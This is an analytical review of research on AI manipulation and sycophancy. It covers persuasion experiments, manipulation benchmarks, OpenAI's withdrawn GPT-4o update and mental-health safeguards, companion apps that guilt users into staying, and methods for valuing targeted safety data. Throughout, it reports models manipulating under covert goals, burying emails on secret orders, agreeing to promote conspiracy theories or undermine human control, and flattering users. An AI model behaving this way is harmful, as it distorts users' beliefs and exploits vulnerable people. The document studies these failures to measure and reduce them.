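These rates depend on a judge that was right on 95% of the examples experts had chosen as clear, but agreed with people on only 57% of a set of hard cases. The researchers had validated it only on policy conversations, so they report no rates for finance or health.

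### Persuasion by subject and country

The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. A group's odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in a group that talked to the model by the odds in the control group. In the finance experiments, 316 people who talked to the model strengthened their belief and 328 did not, while in the control group 99 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is (316 / 328) / (99 / 489), or 4.76.

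Each cell in the next table gives the result for the model told to manipulate, then the result for the model given only a covert goal. An asterisk marks a difference from the control group that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway to the extreme of their original side | 1.46\*, 1.39\* | 4.76\*, 3.53\* | 1.04, 0.73\* |
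| Changed sides | 2.10\*, 1.83\* | 3.44\*, 3.05\* | 1.42\*, 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34\*, 1.25\* | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52\*, 1.38\* | 1.16, 1.02 |

The model had by far the largest effect on beliefs about finance. Of the people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate, 62% risked their bonus on the investment, compared with 52% of the control group. In health, the model given only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

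The health result reflects a more persuasive control condition, not people's resistance to influence about health. The model instructed to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible participants in the health experiments and 49% in finance. In the control groups, the health cards, which participants took for reviews from focus groups, strengthened beliefs 58% of the time, against 17% for the finance cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards for medical subjects may have made it less engaging, though they didn't test this. If so, existing safety training limited a harm it wasn't specifically designed to prevent.

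Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, seek advice or spend money. A company that had tested only beliefs, and only in the UK and the US, would have learned little about what its model could lead people in India to do.

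### More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence

In the policy experiments, how often a model used manipulative cues (what Akbulut and colleagues call propensity) was a poor guide to how much it influenced people (efficacy). Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue, compared with giving the model only a covert goal. But 40% of participants signed the petition after talking to the model told to manipulate and 39% after talking to the one with only a covert goal, compared with 34% of the control group. The two models didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

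Elsewhere, explicit instructions did strengthen more beliefs in both finance and health, and they led more people to change sides on health. The safest conclusion is that the connection is inconsistent, not that manipulative tactics never work.

Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model might, for example, have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

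The outcome figures also mix manipulation with ordinary persuasion. More than 90% of replies from the second policy model had no manipulative cue, so facts and arguments may account for most of its influence. A conversation may also hold people's attention better than the cards the control group read. Separating these effects would require an experiment with a model that argued openly for one side with good evidence.

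Developers have reason to measure both how a model treats people and how often it changes their minds. Training that removed appeals to guilt would make a model more respectful, but these results give no reason to expect that the model would change fewer minds. A developer who tracked only changed minds could miss a model that treated people badly without persuading them.

### Can one test measure manipulation?

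The results so far vary by tactic, subject and country. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that they vary just as much by task, and that even "manipulation" may be too broad a category for a single test.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings when the instructions allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and four of the ten pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. The most manipulative model in a debate, where one side had to argue for a falsehood, was the least manipulative as a seller answering questions about a product.

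The factors that made manipulation more likely also varied by setting. When a model could misstate facts, the main factor was how much it needed to mislead someone to succeed. When it could misrepresent its plans or act against someone's interests, its instructions and any penalties mattered more. In a sixth setting, a model sorted someone's email under a secret order to bury certain messages. The researchers correctly predicted that instructions and penalties would matter more there too. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried the messages, but Llama 3.3 70B buried about a fifth of them even when told not to let the topic affect its decisions.

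Six models are too few for precise correlations, and some of the measures are only loosely related to manipulation. In one game, the score was how little a model paid into a shared fund. Paying little is selfish but doesn't necessarily interfere with anyone's reasoning. Low correlations are less surprising if the tests were measuring different things.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger comparison, which ran adapted versions of nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between model rankings was only 0.25.

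Scores on the five reliable tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with each other (0.56 on average), while scores on the three reliable tests of manipulation were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In the manipulation tests, a model had to argue for a false claim, talk someone into a donation as a con artist, or trick someone into saying a code word. With only eight tests, this difference could be due to chance. It also depends on the classification of one test, which Dementaviciute and colleagues counted as rational persuasion. In that test, the request is harmless but the model can choose from 15 manipulative strategies.

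The paper's most useful finding is that a model can score low on manipulation tests because it is unwilling to manipulate rather than unable to. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. It refused every round of the code-word game. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

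This is fairly good evidence that something in recent models' training restrains manipulation they could carry out. But the instructions in all these tests openly asked for persuasion, often of an obviously dishonest kind. A model could pass by recognising a bad request, so the tests don't cover manipulative answers to innocent questions.

Even if manipulation is too broad a category, developers would learn more from testing several tactics in each of the main settings where they expect people to use a model than from giving each tactic one test of its own. A gaslighting test set only in counselling sessions would have the same weakness as a manipulation test set only in a sales office, because each covers only one setting.

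### Attempts to persuade people of harmful ideas

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures whether a model tries to persuade, rather than whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Another model judged whether each message tried to persuade. The researchers measured attempts partly because it would be unethical to test whether such messages work on people.

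Many models that always refused to help with a crime directly were willing to persuade someone else to commit it. In the August 2025 results, even the most cautious of four leading models tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. Training models to refuse one form of a request had failed to cover a closely related form, although both were openly harmful.

Some later models show that developers can close this gap. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful subjects. Both models still complied with at least 80% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including the clearly harmful ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%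 of the clearly harmful requests.

Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended on how long it was set to reason. It attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings. Rates for earlier Gemini versions had also risen and fallen between releases, so a good result for one version is weak evidence of how the next will behave.

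It isn't clear whether the improvements came from work on this particular harm. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the research organisation FAR.AI reports that it had shared the first results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the next versions of their models made far fewer attempts. The timing suggests that the test prompted the companies to address this harm, but better general training could also have reduced the attempts.

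### Other tests of manipulative behaviour

PersuSafety, the test in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), records whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task and which unethical tactics it uses in the conversation. Stronger models were generally better at achieving unethical goals. Models used more unethical tactics when under pressure to succeed or when they stood to benefit, much as DeepSeek-V3.2 did under hostile instructions.

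*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests single replies for manipulative design, using 660 prompts meant to bring out six faults in 14 models, all now several generations old. When asked to summarise or rephrase a text, the models changed its meaning in 79% of cases. In other tests, they encouraged a sense of friendship with the user in 77% of cases and showed sycophancy in only 13%. The overall rate of 48% includes harmful content in general, one of the six faults, so it isn't purely a measure of manipulation.

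A model's overall rate, or its rate in one category, can hide a high rate in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of the 14 models, at 30%, and was sycophantic in only 3% of cases. But it altered the meaning of texts in 84% of cases, more than the average model did.

In tests for bias toward a company's own products, Kran and colleagues also found that a Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently than other judges did. This is reason for some caution about GPT-5.4's result in *CogManip*, where the only judge came from the same developer.

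ChatbotManip, a 2025 dataset by Contro and colleagues, covers eight manipulation strategies in four everyday settings, according to *CogManip*. The two tests have overlapping aims but divide manipulation into different numbers of tactics, so their overall scores wouldn't be directly comparable even for the same model.

### When users pressure the model

*GaslightBench* tests whether users can talk a model out of easily checked facts with flattery, false citations and other forms of pressure, not whether the model manipulates users. Leading models answered 92% to 98% of single prompts correctly. They differed more over four-turn conversations, where accuracy ranged from about 60% to 98%.

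*Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* shows that a simple defence against this kind of pressure can help one model much more than another. Without the defence, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions about videos fell from 69% to 31% after a user denied the correct answer. Instructing the model to rely on the video cut the share of correct answers it abandoned from 55% to 9%. With the same instruction, the share Qwen3-VL abandoned fell only from 72% to 64%.

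## What happened when a harm had no test of its own before release?

Researchers who design a test for manipulation have to guess how people will use a model. Released products have real users, and when something goes wrong, the company sometimes explains which of its checks failed. In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much.

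### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the updated model's replies as overly supportive but disingenuous. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

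OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

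Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though none of the individual scores have changed.

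According to OpenAI, its existing training limited sycophancy until the company changed the training mixture. This is some evidence that general training can cover a harm, but also that a later update can remove that coverage.

The update went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
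| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether replies seem helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

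None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and hadn't told the expert testers to look for the problem. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI hadn't made that work part of the release process either.

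The user trial was a particularly poor substitute for a sycophancy test, because people often like sycophantic replies. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

A sycophancy score would have given the testers more concrete evidence, but it might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, which it used mostly to track progress. A test can prevent a bad release only if someone has the authority to act on a bad result.

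OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither emergency measure required a dataset of sycophantic conversations, although OpenAI said it would also refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

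The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It also said problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was imprecise and user trials looked good.

GPT-4o still showed sycophancy after OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months later than first planned. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model and was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. A California court has since combined several ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The claims in such lawsuits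 are allegations and don't establish what the model caused.

The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI needed a sycophancy test. It is much weaker evidence about how often general training fails, because harms that training prevents don't lead to incident reports. Estimating the failure rate would also require counting the harms that had no test and caused no trouble.

### Targeted work on distress and dependence

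OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a much more deliberate effort. It covers conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania or delusion, involve suicide or self-harm, or suggest emotional reliance on the chatbot. Emotional reliance is the closest of these to manipulation, because a chatbot can encourage it, as some models did in *CogManip*. Delusions are closely related to sycophancy, since the main danger is a chatbot that agrees with them.

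OpenAI first mapped the possible harms and began to measure them. It then had outside experts review its definitions, trained the model, changed the product and measured again. The definitions were detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how a model should and shouldn't reply. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that damages a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

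More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. The product changes included easier access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. The targeted training data was combined with other targeted defences, so the results don't isolate the effect of the data.

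In the table, "before" is the version of GPT-5 from August 2025 and "after" is the version from October.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
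| Satisfactory replies in difficult test conversations, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The percentages are small, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts them to about 560,000 users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

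Such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. Per million messages, it would flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is too few to reveal much about how a model treats them, so a developer needs a test designed for that purpose.

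### How much did the targeted work add?

OpenAI didn't compare the October model with a copy that had received the same amount of extra general training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives scores for harms that the project didn't target, and these are the closest thing to a control group. (A system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model.) Each score is the share of replies to difficult prompts that complied with OpenAI's policy.

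| Category | August | October | Share of the gap to a perfect score that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% | 58% |
| Non-violent crime | 72.0% | 80.0% | 29% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% | 15% |
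| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | None |

Across the nine untargeted categories, the median improvement closed about 26% of the gap. The two newly targeted harms improved far more, which is hard to explain if the October update simply made the model better at everything. But scores also rose in eight of the nine untargeted categories, so the update may have included general improvements or produced some transfer.

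The way OpenAI built the tests probably exaggerates the difference. It based them on cases that its existing models handled badly, and the tests for emotional reliance and mental health were new. A model whose answers vary will tend to do better on a second try at cases chosen because it failed them, even if it hasn't improved. OpenAI also used the same guides to teach the model and track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model had learned the company's view of a good reply.

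The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer bad replies, a clear improvement but a less dramatic one than the jump from 27% to 92%. They were comparing against GPT-4o, so the difference also includes any improvement between GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good reply to someone in distress seems to be partly a matter of professional opinion.

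OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that, before the October update, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If this figure and the clinicians' 39% measured the same thing, then for every 100 poor replies from GPT-4o, the original GPT-5 gave at most 75 and the updated model gave 61. The October update would then have removed at most 19% of the remaining poor replies, well below the estimated 65% in real use. But the 25% and 39% figures probably measure different things, and GPT-5's original training may also have targeted some of these harms. OpenAI's published numbers aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from general training.

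The update may also have made the model less accurate. On a test of short factual questions, its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52% and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. These changes are small, but their direction matches Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models make more factual errors.

### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Within weeks, OpenAI described both as part of its baseline safety review in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1. Suicide and self-harm were already standard tests.

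OpenAI later replaced fixed test conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. Such tests can catch dependence that builds gradually. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in conversations with these simulated users.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
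|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The fall in the self-harm score was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because its trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would keep monitoring. The decision is hard to reconcile with the company's promise after the GPT-4o incident to block launches on imperfect evidence even when user trials look good. In the decision's favour, the new model still scored higher than any listed version from before June, and the test consists of deliberately difficult conversations. But such conversations are very rare, and user trials are least informative about rare conversations.

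Per-message scores can also make a difference look smaller than it is. If every reply were equally likely to break the policy, a 20-reply conversation would have a 20% chance of containing at least one violation at a score of 98.9%, and a 55% chance at 96.1%. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make both probabilities lower. OpenAI also found no statistically significant change in emotional reliance.

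OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tests. OpenAI taught Astra the Model Spec's principles through a large and varied set of examples, and also taught it specifically how to respond to signs of mental health problems. These are the two approaches that people in the dispute over coverage recommend, so the improvement can't show which one worked.

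Sycophancy is less visible in that system card than emotional reliance is. OpenAI included sections on deception, such as a model's false reports about its own coding work, but none of the headings on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy or manipulation. Other sections may cover some of the same behaviour, but no section is devoted to whether Astra flatters its users more than earlier models did.

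Testing for a few named harms can also leave gaps between them. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most tests in this area have focused on emergencies, so developers know less about how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. More than 80 licensed experts helped create the new test, which covers a wider range of conversations. It would suit the case of the woman who wanted help apologising to her sister much better than an emergency test would. OpenAI lists the test in its system cards from October, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

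Results from outside the company suggest a similar pattern. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still respond poorly when suicide comes up in creative writing or roleplay. Models may have improved most in the situations developers had tested and trained them for. But fiction is also harder to judge, because a dark story can be harmless.

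Because danger is hard to recognise from context, OpenAI built a more specialised defence. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect a request with warning signs from earlier messages. A separate model also writes short safety notes that ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious concern. In tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

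This defence would be hard to get from general training alone, because a model can't respond to a warning sign in a conversation it has no record of. The defence covers only self-harm and harm to others, though the same approach could in principle reveal that a chatbot has made someone steadily more dependent on it over several weeks.

A company's own tests can also produce more favourable results than an outsider's. GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's standards in 92% of difficult conversations with users under 18 about emotional reliance, and OpenAI reported that Astra improved on all six of its tests for this age group. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI and Common Sense Media may have used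 different standards as well as different conversations.

### When an app pressures people to stay

OpenAI at least had a written rule against sycophancy. Some companies may benefit from manipulation, in which case better safety training is unlikely to be enough. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye.

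The researchers collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave to goodbye messages and checked them for six tactics, including guilt, hints that the user was about to miss something and role-played attempts to hold the user back. Five of the apps used at least one of these tactics in an average of 37% of their replies. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used any.

The researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 US adults to test whether the tactics work. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. This is better evidence of harm than a judge's score for manipulative language, because it measures what people did. However, sending a few extra messages doesn't show that people became dependent in a lasting way.

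Flourish's result suggests that companion chatbots don't have to use emotional pressure, but it doesn't explain why the other apps did. A company might have instructed its chatbot to prolong conversations or trained it on data that rewarded long ones. Or the chatbot might have imitated clingy fictional characters, and nobody checked for it. Only the last case would be a plain gap in safety training.

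A company can make a model much more manipulative by giving it a covert goal, as Akbulut and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can reduce this risk by training models to resist manipulative instructions from the companies that use them, and GPT-5.4's steadiness in *CogManip* suggests that this is possible. But a company that wants its model to use emotional pressure can choose a less resistant one or retrain an open model, as Li and colleagues retrained Llama 2.

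The GPT-4o incident was partly a training gap and partly a product choice. OpenAI didn't want a sycophantic model, but it chose to reward replies that earned a thumbs-up. A dataset against sycophancy might have offset that reward for a while, but OpenAI could have undone the effect by later giving user ratings more weight.

Separate tests are useful whatever causes the manipulation, and outsiders can run them. De Freitas and colleagues didn't need the apps' training data or the companies' permission to see how the chatbots said goodbye. A company that profits from manipulation has little reason to fix it voluntarily, which is part of the argument for laws on companion chatbots. The profit may not last, though, because the tactics that kept people in the conversation also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app.

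## How can the added value of a targeted dataset or defence be measured?

A developer whose model gaslights or flatters users can probably reduce the problem by training it on examples of better replies. To show that the targeting itself helped, the developer has to compare the result with the same model trained instead on an equal amount of extra general safety data. Li and colleagues' gaslighting study lacks this comparison.

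### Four versions of one model

A fair experiment starts with four copies of one model and gives three of them extra training.

| Version | Extra training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Shows how often the model fails already |
| B | 2,000 conversations of general safety data | Shows what more general training achieves |
| C | 2,000 conversations aimed at gaslighting | Shows, against B, what the targeting adds |
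| D | 1,000 conversations of each kind | Shows whether a mixture beats either kind alone |

A fair comparison between B and C depends on B's general data. If B learns from refusals of bomb-making requests, C will easily outperform it, but only because such refusals don't prevent gaslighting. B should instead learn from honest, considerate replies to ordinary messages, written by the same people or model as C's data and in conversations of similar length. D gets the same total amount of data as B and C, since a version with twice as much could do better for that reason alone.

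All four versions then take the same tests. The gaslighting test should come from a different source than the training data, with different writers and settings and no psychologist character. Further tests should cover other harms, because a dataset that also reduces guilt-tripping is more useful than one that doesn't. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect whether a model has become evasive.

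The judge and the instructions must also stay the same throughout. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks and concludes that their scores depend on the testing protocol and aren't intrinsic properties of a model. A gap of a few points between B and C means little if different judges scored them.

The same design works for filters and instructions. A developer who wants to add "don't gaslight the user" to a model's standing instructions should compare it with a general instruction, such as "be honest and respect the user's judgement", as well as with no instruction.

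Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this experiment in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, then trained copies on 1,000 examples each, half about helpfulness. The other 500 examples covered many kinds of harm for the broad copies, but only either harassment or illegal acts for the narrow copies. The narrow copies became significantly safer than the starting model on a general safety test and on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the narrow data.

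This is evidence that safety data on one harm can reduce another. But the starting model had no safety training, so almost any safety data could have helped it, and it was tested on harmful requests. A developer with a finished chatbot needs to know what 500 more examples would add to the chatbot's existing training.

The researchers also wrote the safe answers according to four ethical outlooks, including one based on duties and one based on consequences. The outlooks ranked differently after narrow training than after broad training. A developer therefore can't tell from good results on familiar harms which training will carry over best to unfamiliar ones, and has to test that directly.

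### Leaving out one kind of manipulation

Running the full comparison for every named tactic would take a lot of work. An easier way to find out which tactics need their own data is to train a model on all but one of several kinds of manipulation, then test it on the kind left out. If it does about as well as a model trained on all of them, the omitted kind doesn't need separate data.

One reply can belong to several kinds of manipulation. "After all I've done for you, you're imagining things" is both a guilt trip and gaslighting, so it would spoil an experiment meant to leave out gaslighting. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes a way to avoid this problem in experiments on harmful requests. A model labelled each example with every category that applied, and the researchers kept only examples in the training category but not the test category.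 They checked the result by hand and also removed overlapping examples from the test.

A detector may also score badly on a category withheld from its training data just because too little data was left, so developers should replace the examples they remove. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for detecting when a model is becoming misaligned during training. When all data on harmful advice was withheld, the detector missed 7.6% of the dangerous cases in that category. It missed 31.7% for Qwen, but the other categories contained only eight dangerous examples for that model.

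Training on one kind at a time gives a fuller picture. The failure rates in this table are invented.

| Training data (equal amounts) | Gaslighting | Guilt-tripping | Flattery | Encouraging dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety data | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gaslighting | 2% | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| Guilt-tripping | 4% | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| Flattery | 10% | 11% | 3% | 5% |
| Encouraging dependence | 9% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

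In this example, data on gaslighting also reduces guilt-tripping, and data on flattery also reduces encouragement to depend on the chatbot, but data on either pair has little effect on the other. The developer could reasonably build two datasets instead of four, one about pressure and one about pleasing the user. If each dataset had reduced only the tactic it covered, the developer would have needed all four. No targeted data would have been worth collecting if every row had looked like the first.

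The table also shows how a leave-one-out result can mislead. A model trained on everything except gaslighting would probably still do well on gaslighting, because its data would include guilt-tripping. That result would show that gaslighting data is unnecessary when guilt-tripping data is present, but not that general training covers both.

Research on models' internal workings gives some reason to expect safety training to transfer partially between kinds of harm. Different harms may share a mechanism, but *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that signals specific to one category of harm also affect whether a model refuses. A developer can't tell from this which manipulation tactics share a mechanism.

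### A formula for added value

The results of the four-way comparison can go into a simple estimate:

added value = N × S × (f_general − f_targeted) × P + T − C

- N is the number of exposures, meaning conversations in which the harm could occur while the model is in use.
- S is severity, the average harm done by one failure.
- f_general and f_targeted are the failure rates of versions B and C.
- P is the chance that the gap between them would otherwise persist, for example because the next round of general training won't close it.
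- T is transfer, the value of any reduction in other harms beyond what the general data achieves.
- C is the extra cost of the targeted data, including side effects such as unnecessary refusals.

Severity, transfer and cost must be expressed in the same unit to be compared. Money is the easiest unit to calculate with, though putting a price on a harm like self-doubt is crude.

Suppose a company expects 20 million conversations in which gaslighting could occur (all numbers here are invented). General data reduces the failure rate to 0.4% and targeted data reduces it to 0.1%, so the targeted data would prevent 60,000 more failures. The company gives a 50% chance that this gap would otherwise persist and values each prevented failure at $5, for a main benefit of $150,000. Transfer to other kinds of manipulation adds $20,000. Building and testing the dataset costs $100,000 more than using general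 data, and 20,000 unnecessary refusals at $1 each add $20,000 to the cost. The added value is $150,000 + $20,000 − $120,000, or $50,000.

| Change to the example | Added value |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| General data reaches a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.4% | −$50,000 |
| The chance that the gap persists is 25% | −$25,000 |
| Each failure does $50 of harm | $1.4 million |
| The company wrongly compares with the untreated model, which fails 2% of the time | $850,000 |

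Whether the dataset is worthwhile here depends on the gap between the two failure rates. The dataset breaks even at a gap of 0.2 percentage points, and comparing it with the untreated model overstates its value by a factor of 17. Severity affects the total just as much and is harder to estimate. But if the gap is zero, the main benefit is zero however severe the harm is, and only transfer could justify the dataset.

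A small experiment couldn't measure this gap. With 1,000 test conversations per version, the company would expect about four failures from B and one from C, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 3,400 conversations per version for an 80% chance of detecting that C is better. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) does a similar calculation for a fall from 1% to 0.5% and gets 3,679 prompts per version. A test the size of AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that fall only about 23% of the time.

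With 100 times as many conversations, the benefit in the example would rise to $15 million and the cost of unnecessary refusals to $2 million, while the cost of building the dataset would be negligible by comparison. A very large developer should therefore care more about a dataset's side effects than about what it costs to build.

### What does a test with no failures prove?

If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, since a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

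Two forms of open gaslighting never appeared in *CogManip*. With 1,000 dialogues per model, the upper limit on any one model's failure rate for these forms is 0.3%. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot, that rate would mean 1.5 million failures a week. The test couldn't distinguish this from zero failures.

Kaur argues that such tests are still informative if developers say which claims the tests support. The next table gives the number of failure-free trials needed for four claims. "Odds" means how much more likely the failure rate at the top of the column is than half that rate.

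| What a clean result would show | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of the higher rate have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

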